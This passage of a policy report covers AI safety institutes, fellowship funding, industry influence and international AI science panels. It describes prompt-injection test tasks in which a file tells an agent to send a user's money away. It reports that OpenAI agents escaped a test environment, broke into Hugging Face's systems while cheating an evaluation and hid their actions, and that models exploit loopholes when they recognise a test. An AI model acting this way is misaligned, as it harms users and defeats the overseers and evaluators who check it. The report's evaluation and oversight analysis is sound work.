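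A particular matter can be a contract, an investigation, a test of one company's model, or a regulation aimed at a small group, such as the few companies that develop frontier models. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt. Otherwise the employee has to sell the asset, stay out of the matter or get a written waiver. The statute does not cover Congress, so a fellow in a senator's office follows the Senate's own ethics rules.

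Suppose a researcher at a privately held AI company is offered a post at an agency that tests frontier models. The researcher owns $400,000 in company shares and has another $900,000 in unvested shares, which the company has promised to transfer on set dates if the researcher still works there.

Companies normally cancel unvested shares when someone resigns. The researcher would lose $900,000, but those shares would no longer create a conflict. The company might offer something kinder:

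- It could grant a leave of absence during which the shares keep vesting. The researcher would still be its employee and would have to avoid every matter that affects it. The ban on outside pay might rule out the arrangement altogether.
- It could hand over the unvested shares early as a leaving present. Ethics rules treat a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer as a reason to keep the recipient away from cases involving that employer for two years.

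A researcher who kept the remaining $400,000 in shares couldn't test the company's models and probably couldn't help write rules for frontier developers. Testing rivals' models might also be prohibited, since a bad result for a competitor could raise the value of the shares. That would leave the researcher little work to do, so selling the shares is better, although a private company may restrict sales and the researcher may have to wait for it to arrange a buyback.

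If the shares have gained $300,000, a 20% tax on the gain would come to $60,000. The government can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets an employee postpone the tax by moving the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. The employee has to get the certificate before selling, and special government employees aren't eligible. Even after the sale, a separate impartiality rule would normally bar the researcher from cases involving the former employer for a year, unless the agency gave permission.

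These rules deal with the shares quite well, but they don't address the $900,000, which is the bigger deterrent. Selling every share also wouldn't have kept Collin Burns at the testing centre. The administration removed him, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

### The 2023 dispute over who pays the fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation published in October, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had incubated Horizon's fellowship and spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class. It also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

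Critics said the fellows belonged to a network that pushed Washington towards the long-term risks of AI and away from rules on harms AI was already causing. They also saw a conflict of interest, because a focus on distant dangers might spare AI companies from stricter rules in the meantime. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that three senators who led the work on AI legislation each had such a fellow. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had one who had come directly from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, considered it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

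Zwetsloot, who had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor, replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". He said Horizon took no policy positions, refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence particular policies, and let fellows and their hosts set the agenda. As for fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of the companies because of what they had seen there.

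The reply is convincing about whether the donor instructs fellows, but much less so about how fellows are selected. A donor doesn't need to tell fellows what to think if the programme tends to attract and choose people who already share the donor's worries. The charge that the fellows served the companies was weak, because Blumenthal had just announced plans to license AI developers. Most companies would find that a nuisance, though a cynic could answer that licences keep out smaller competitors.

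Horizon has more funders now. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, reports $30.1 million from 11 grant-makers between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, is still the largest, with $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage money for other donors, so the totals don't show who gave it. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government funding. It could settle more of the argument by naming the donors behind the $14 million. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

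The complaint about distant risks is also weaker now. In 2023, an AI model breaking out of its test environment was hypothetical, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models did it. But the objection to private funding doesn't depend on who was right about the risks, because a senator who relies on a fellow for technical advice is still relying on someone a private donor has made available.

### How AI companies influence policy

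Outside influence can come from AI companies as well as private donors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied the companies' influence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about, so successful lobbying for a good policy doesn't count.

Wei held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. No interviewee came from a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

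| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Executives' and engineers' status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, which is what most people mean when they accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one once there were rules to enforce.

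One academic interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that some government jobs are funded only if an outside party pays for them, and that companies can do so. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because experts talk legislators out of unworkable ideas or because they bring the industry's assumptions with them, and probably both happen. The same staffer observed that companies can support academics who sincerely agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This is the same selection problem that arises with philanthropic funding, except that a company chooses whom to support.

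Seventeen interviews can't show how often any of this happens or whether it works. The researchers found interviewees partly through their own contacts, and the counts measure what those people considered important. The study also provides little evidence about philanthropic influence, because its definition covers only industry. Wei was then a fellow at RAND, a research organisation whose head, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

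*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

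This fits the interviews better than it might seem, because only one of Wei's interviewees mentioned companies flooding officials with information. If companies get their way, they probably do so earlier and less publicly, in private meetings and in deciding which problems reach the agenda. Citations are also a rough measure of evidence, since a company can describe its unpublished tests without citing anything.

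Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles about major AI events for signs of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News reports are useful for finding out which methods companies use, but they are a poor guide to how common each one is, because journalists don't write about meetings where nothing improper happened.

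### Do the placements work?

No published evaluation appears to test whether these fellowships or assignments change government decisions. *Personnel Mobility Program*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted how many people began assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) at selected agencies from 2016 to 2020. These counts show how much the agencies used the law, but not whether the researchers they borrowed influenced anyone's views.

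The evidence on fellows' careers is a little better. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's own advertisement on PCDN, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, also gives 100% but counts people who went on to graduate school. Neither figure shows how many stayed in government, because a job at a think tank counts as policy work.

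Horizon also selects people who want such careers and then helps them find jobs, so many might have gone into policy anyway. It could check this by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them were also working in policy three years later, the 100% figure would overstate the fellowship's effect on careers. Its effect on decisions would be harder to measure, because a fellow's best work often goes into a confidential memo, and a senator then presents it as their own opinion.

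## Institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia, and their joint tests

Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia each have an AI safety institute. These institutes have fewer frontier researchers to recruit than those in Britain or the United States, and most have far less money than AISI. They compensate by borrowing staff, relying on universities and public laboratories, and testing models with other countries.

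### Four hosts and four budgets

A staff total doesn't show how many people can test a model, so the table also gives the number of authors each country had on the report of a joint test in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) estimated these numbers from the order of the names on that report. The budgets for Singapore, Canada and Australia come from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

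| | Japan | Singapore | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | February 2024 | May 2024 | November 2024 | Announced November 2025, working in 2026 |
| Host | IPA, a public technology agency | A centre at Nanyang Technological University | A government department | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Budget | ¥380 million, then a one-off ¥8.8 billion | About A$11 million a year | About A$50 million over five years | A$29.4 million over four years |
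| Authors on the 2025 report | 3 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| Main employer | IPA and the bodies that lend it people | Probably the university | The government, with some outside academics on grants | The government |
| One output | Open-source tool for safety tests | Test of data leaks by AI agents, with Korea | Paper on what evaluators should publish | Cyber tests in 2025, before the institute existed |

AISI's £66 million a year is well over A$100 million, which is at least ten times what Singapore, Canada or Australia spends.

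Japan's government has been unusually frank about its institute's weaknesses. According to an overview by Japan AISI (2026), 12 ministries and agencies and five public technical bodies take part in the institute. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, worked at IBM Japan and is still chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. The Sompo job is a much smaller conflict of interest than a job at OpenAI would be, because an insurer uses AI but doesn't build frontier models. There is still a slight conflict, because many of the institute's publications are guides for companies that use AI.

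In April 2026 *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute, counted 31 staff, some of whom also held posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. It concluded that the institute lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or test models itself, and so had produced only guides for companies. Others built the technical products that the institute put its name on. The National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and the electronics company NEC and other contractors built a tool that checks models for harmful output. Nobody at the institute was checking models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave.

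In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for Japan's AI safety institute to have a staff of 200, similar to its British counterpart. The government then provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the earlier sum, although some of it pays for robot safety research at another public body. The draft plan sets a target of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. It calls for ministries to second 13 people for one or two years: three to run the organisation, one to deal with foreign institutes, five to work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three to work on security, and one to survey how people use AI. None of these jobs is mainly about testing frontier models. The institute is hiring researchers directly for that work, and the governing party wants it to pay them more than civil servants.

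A map by Japan AISI shows that the Digital Trust Centre, an existing university centre, became Singapore's AI safety institute. This meant the government did not have to build a laboratory, and the centre now leads much of the international testing.

Canada's institute does more than fund outside academics, though people often describe it that way. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, says in AAP's *AI on a budget* that it is based in a government department. Nine people worked on the July 2025 test for it. But Japan's Cabinet Office groups it with Singapore's and Korea's as institutes that rely on open-source tools and the research community, and Canada also helped AISI set up the Alignment Project's research grants.

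Australia copied the British and Canadian arrangement. Its institute analyses and tests AI and supports regulators, but doesn't regulate. Planning papers released by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show officials recruiting staff and setting up computer systems before starting tests. In May 2026 the institute agreed with AISI to share research findings and work on evaluation methods. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in the Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations, argues for spending up to A$100 million a year, more than 13 times the current average. Australia had no institute when 14 Australians worked on the joint report, so these technical staff must have come from other public bodies. It is unclear how many of them Australia can move or lend to the institute.

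### A network of ten

The four institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. Britain now coordinates the network. The American centre participates in part to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026).

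The members have published three joint tests. In the first, from November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. In the second, from February 2025, they and other members tested two models in ten languages. An automated scorer disagreed with human reviewers on almost 19% of the Japanese answers.

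### The July 2025 test of AI agents

The third test was the largest. It covered AI agents but mainly studied the testing methods, so *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't name the models. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking. Every member except the United States took part.

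| Participant | Main work |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the fraud and leakage strand, ran its tests and wrote the instructions for human reviewers |
| United Kingdom | Led the hacking strand, ran tests and supplied the statistical method |
| Australia | Ran hacking tests, checked the English reviews |
| EU AI Office | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Contributed tasks, tried another model and another scoring prompt, reviewed French |
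| South Korea | Tried different settings and model sizes, reviewed Korean |
| Japan | Checked the English reviews, reviewed Japanese |
| Canada | Reviewed Farsi, analysed records of the hacking tests |
| Kenya | Wrote ten new fraud tasks, reviewed Kiswahili, analysed records of the hacking tests |

For the fraud and leakage strand, the teams prepared 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and gave the agents simulated tools so that nothing could go wrong in the real world. There were three kinds of task:

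- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses outright.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent reads contains a hostile instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it doesn't carry out the instruction. It fails if it refuses the user's original request.
- A user asks for something harmless that is easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

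The teams translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, and two other models judged the records of the agents' actions. People reviewed the same records. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the human reviewers marked as passed. The discrepancy rate is the share on which a judge model and the human reviewer disagreed, excluding cases the reviewer couldn't assess.

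The larger agent model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, couldn't get its tools to work. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. A single pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish agents that do harm from agents that fail to help, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each kind of task separately.

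The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows why that matters. The smaller model handled sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, by eight percentage points, but the team concluded that this was because it was worse at following hostile instructions in Farsi. It often began a harmful task and then failed to operate the tools. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

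### What makes results comparable

The larger model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. Chance could explain the gap, because with 156 tasks each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, and the teams ran each combination of model and language only once. The automated judges' verdicts also differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked a fail, while a judge model might mark a pass because the agent hadn't finished. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that relied on such a judge could easily conclude that a model was safe in Telugu when the judge had missed its failures.

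Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as harm, for instance whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor. The teams concluded that they should settle such cases before testing. Translation caused problems too, because a tool stops working if someone translates a name in the task but not in the program code. The teams decided to follow the habits of programmers in each language, which often meant leaving variable names in English.

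In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. Then they changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt only one model's performance. The report's body and summary differ on which model that was.

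Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one challenge said to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py", and that mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The second model may therefore have looked less capable than it was.

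Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The teams warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and it didn't for Claude Mythos Preview, which was still making progress near 100 million tokens in AISI's tests. The advice to check that every task is solvable will still apply to newer models, but advice about settings goes out of date as models change.

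Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) then took up one of the gaps and tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, when nobody is attacking them. They built more realistic tools and looked at whether an agent recognised a password as sensitive and could tell colleagues from outsiders.

### Who got to run the models

Adan and colleagues used the published records of all three joint tests to identify what each member had done. The institutes that led a test also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of the three. Kenya's role grew from reviewing answers in the second test to writing tasks on phishing and impersonation for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own method.

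National wealth alone doesn't explain this, since Canada is in the same position as Kenya. Canada may have preferred language work, and, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the published records may leave out some of the smaller participants' work. Dividing the work also makes sense when only one team has a working platform. But a country that has never run the test will find it hard to repeat it on a new model. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the test to lead. Direct access would have been easy to provide in the hacking strand, because both models were openly available.

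### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check the records for errors, state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures. These practices are uncontroversial, but the July 2025 test shows how hard it is to follow them all at once.

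The network also listed five open questions. By its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, single institutes had written papers on three of them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone.
- Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while holding back details that would help attackers or let developers train on the questions.
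- France's advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a result could change, and to start with quick tests.

Two questions remained without a paper: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm, and how flexible a standard report template should be. The members also completed their first joint guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, bringing out a model's full ability, and keeping records. They plan to cover agents next.

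### What an institute gives up by borrowing

Borrowed and grant-funded researchers cost an institute less than a large permanent staff. Academics can also choose their own questions and publish their findings, and they bring skills that a testing laboratory rarely has, such as fluent Farsi. This arrangement works well for writing guides, building benchmarks and checking translations.

It works less well when the evidence is secret. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, most of them run on grants, free computing credits or volunteers' time, and found no recorded access to a model before its release. The projects' results could therefore come only after the developer had decided to release the model. Free credits can also compromise independence. Uhura, a test in six African languages, evaluated OpenAI's models with credits from OpenAI, where several of its authors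 worked.

Hosting an institute in a public agency doesn't guarantee access to models either. Japan's institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to exchange information and develop tests, but it includes no commitment to early access. The governing party wants developers to ask the institute to test frontier models before release. Developers will have little reason to ask until the institute can run a serious test and keep the results secure, so the plan to use Japan's security-clearance system matters as much as the extra money.

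The other weakness is that little may remain when people leave. All 12 African projects depended on temporary resources, and none recorded a permanent team with its own computers and several years of funding. Japan has more money but a similar problem. In one programme described by Japan's Cabinet Office, funds pass through the economy ministry and IPA to private companies, which do the work. Unless the institute's own staff can maintain and improve the tools, it will have to hire the companies again for each new generation of models.

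As in the EU, secondees take what they learn back to their ministries, which is what the governing party wants. But with 13 secondees staying one or two years each, the institute would have to replace between six and 13 people a year. It can manage that in planning and foreign relations, but the people who run the tests should be permanent, even if that means a smaller institute.

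## International scientific reports: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Most governments have no team that could test a frontier model, and even those with an institute need to know what researchers elsewhere have found. Two groups of researchers now summarise existing research for them but don't test models themselves. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and whose second edition appeared in February 2026. The other is a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, and he also sits on the EU's scientific panel.

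### Who can change the Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues credit well over 100 people in the 2026 edition, but only a minority of them control the text.

| Role | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Oversees the report from start to finish and has ultimate responsibility for it |
| Lead writers | 2 | Lead the writing team with the chair |
| Chapter leads | 3 | Lead work on the chapters |
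| Core writers and writing group | 28 | Write the text |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Comment on the full draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Give technical comments on the full draft |
| Industry and civil society reviewers | 18 companies and about 30 other organisations | Comment on the full draft |

Outside specialists read the early drafts, and everyone in the last three rows then reviews a consolidated version. The writers and the chair consider the comments and use those they think appropriate. If OpenAI (one of the 18 companies) and the Chinese nominee both dislike a sentence about models that cheat on safety tests, they can explain why they think the evidence is weak, but they can't delete the sentence.

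The writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility. He would presumably decide if he and the writers disagreed. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent his views.

Governments can influence the report in other ways. Britain owns the copyright, and AISI supplies nine of the 14 people in the secretariat. The other five come from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British government couldn't rewrite a report it disliked, but it could presumably stop supporting it. Ministers can also press their own priorities in a foreword. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data essential, a kind of policy statement the writers avoid.

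The International AI Safety Report avoids policy recommendations because its purpose is to inform policy, and because governments that disagree about policy all need to be able to use it. China, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Britain have nominees on the same advisory panel and could hardly endorse a single list of recommendations. United Nations University (2025) argues more generally that scientific bodies keep their credibility by leaving regulation to others.

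Choosing the subjects still involves judgement about what matters. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. Bengio explains in the foreword that uncertainty is greatest about these risks and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work. Both reasons are sensible, but an official who reads only the Safety Report could easily conclude that scientists worry more about biological weapons than about biased hiring software.

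### How the writers word a disagreement

Researchers disagree sharply about how fast AI will improve by 2030. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call the path uncertain but write that "current trends are consistent with continued improvement". They consider it plausible that progress could slow, plateau, continue at its recent pace or "accelerate dramatically". A shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. These outcomes match the OECD's four scenarios, which contributed to the report.

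The International AI Safety Report uses careful wording about future progress. "Consistent with" means only that the trends don't contradict further improvement, which is a much weaker claim than predicting it. The report calls every outcome "plausible" without ranking them by likelihood. By contrast, it states flatly that leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, because that had already happened.

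An official deciding whether to fund a testing laboratory for five years would want to know whether a dramatic acceleration has a 5% chance or a 40% chance, but the executive summary gives no odds. The UN's climate reports use fixed meanings for words about probability, so that "likely" means at least 66%. A similar scale for AI would show how strongly the writers believe each claim, although they might not be able to agree on the numbers. Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific in this edition by using forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD.

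The International AI Safety Report says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This means the companies failed to show that the models were safe, which a hurried reader may mistake for evidence that they were dangerous.

### Short updates between editions

A yearly report on AI goes out of date before the next one appears. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel later cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, half an hour would grow to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 4 hours within a year.

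The team therefore published two short "Key Updates" between the first and second editions. The first covered new capabilities and their risks. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) covered safeguards and risk management. It had 13 writers, while the full 2026 edition had 33 besides the chair. The second update reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before. It also reported that skilled attackers who get ten attempts still break through safeguards about half the time. An official drafting rules on safeguards in November 2025 could use those figures instead of waiting for the full edition in February.

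### Forty seats at the United Nations

The UN panel's full name is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly adopted its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. The panel must publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and can also publish thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

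Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats during an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applicants. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 members to the General Assembly, which appointed them all in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country, so the members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

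According to Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters that members are unpaid and will probably spend a lot of their own time on the work. As at the OECD, this favours people with a salary from elsewhere.

The United States had let the founding resolution pass but opposed the appointments. They were approved 117 to 2, with Paraguay also voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", adding that authoritarian regimes might influence them. The delegate also complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN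 General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The argument about authority is weak because the panel can't make or enforce rules. The complaint about transparency is stronger, since UN bodies reviewed the candidates and the Assembly received a finished list with exactly as many names as seats. The United States is also missing from the countries that Bengio and colleagues list as having nominees on the Safety Report's advisory panel. Two Americans sit on the UN panel and many helped write the Safety Report, but their government has less reason to accept the findings.

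### Disclosure without exclusion

Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose every financial, professional and personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't bar AI company employees, whereas the EU's rules exclude employees of AI providers if the job could affect their independence. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

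These ties matter less than they would in Brussels, since members of the UN panel don't read companies' confidential files or vote on warnings to a regulator. They could still lead a member to soften a paragraph. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the panel's first report for naming its donors without giving amounts and for leaving unclear how the panel manages members' interests. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy.

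In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The panel's founding resolution calls for donations to be public but doesn't exclude donors with money in AI companies. The simplest improvement would be to publish the amounts and each member's declaration of interest, as the European Commission does with its own panel's declarations.

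### What the panel has published

The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026, after three months of work that included a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers a much wider range of topics than the Safety Report, including farming, jobs, child safety and neglected languages. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do.

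The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that nobody has to endorse in full. They list questions they can't yet answer confidently, including whether gains on single tasks will make whole economies more productive. They write that AI is lowering the level of expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. They counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence about how well any of them work.

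In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel took a political position while trying to be neutral. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system mentioned "human-defined objectives". The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this wording will overlook those people's responsibility. This seems a little harsh, since the panel also writes, as Salvaggio acknowledges, that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. But EU law adopted the OECD's definition almost unchanged, so it is reasonable to worry about the wording early.

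The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, dealt with the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

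The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But the press release also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the other research that the brief cites. The agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, which may mean that they pursued a high score too hard rather than that they had developed an unrelated goal of their own. Thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel issued this one as an unedited advance version in time for a week when world leaders were in New York. This made the brief faster to publish and drew more attention to it, but also made it somewhat less precise.

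### Line-by-line approval in the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. They help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists assess the evidence and write the underlying report.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | Yearly so far, with short updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Every six to seven years |
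| Governments' role before publication | Their nominees comment | No approval | They review drafts and approve the summary |
| Final say on the summary | The chair and writing team | The panel's members | Governments and scientists, by consensus |

Line-by-line approval is slow and, like the OECD's consensus rule, gives every government a chance to weaken the text. But it also makes it hard for governments to reject a summary their own delegates have accepted, and in UN climate talks they rarely do.

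Governments disagreed over this choice when they negotiated the UN panel on AI. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that doesn't explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. Oweke adds that they also didn't want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, but that office now coordinates it.

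Keeping governments out of the drafting is probably right for AI. If the September brief had needed approval by consensus, the United States could have blocked or weakened a document about an American company, and the brief would have taken far longer than two months. The UN says it doesn't review or approve the panel's findings either. Governments that dislike a report can't edit it, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate at a review in 2027 and could decline to renew it.

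The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise between the two systems, in which working groups would publish reports every six months and an advisory council would approve the annual report by a two-thirds majority, so no single member could block it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, doubted that any one body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once. It recommended several complementary efforts, including a UN report with deep involvement from governments. Several efforts now exist, but none has deep government involvement.

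The two AI reports are also not fully independent of each other, so ministers should not count a warning that appears in both as two separate confirmations. Besides Bengio, UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also work on the Safety Report, as senior advisers. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for proof may act too late.

### Evidence without instructions

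The 2026 Safety Report contains useful evidence for officials deciding whether to require tests before a model's release. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing has become harder, because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. An official could conclude that mandatory tests would give false comfort, or that they need to be stricter and more realistic. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these conclusions, and officials in small countries may have nobody else to ask.

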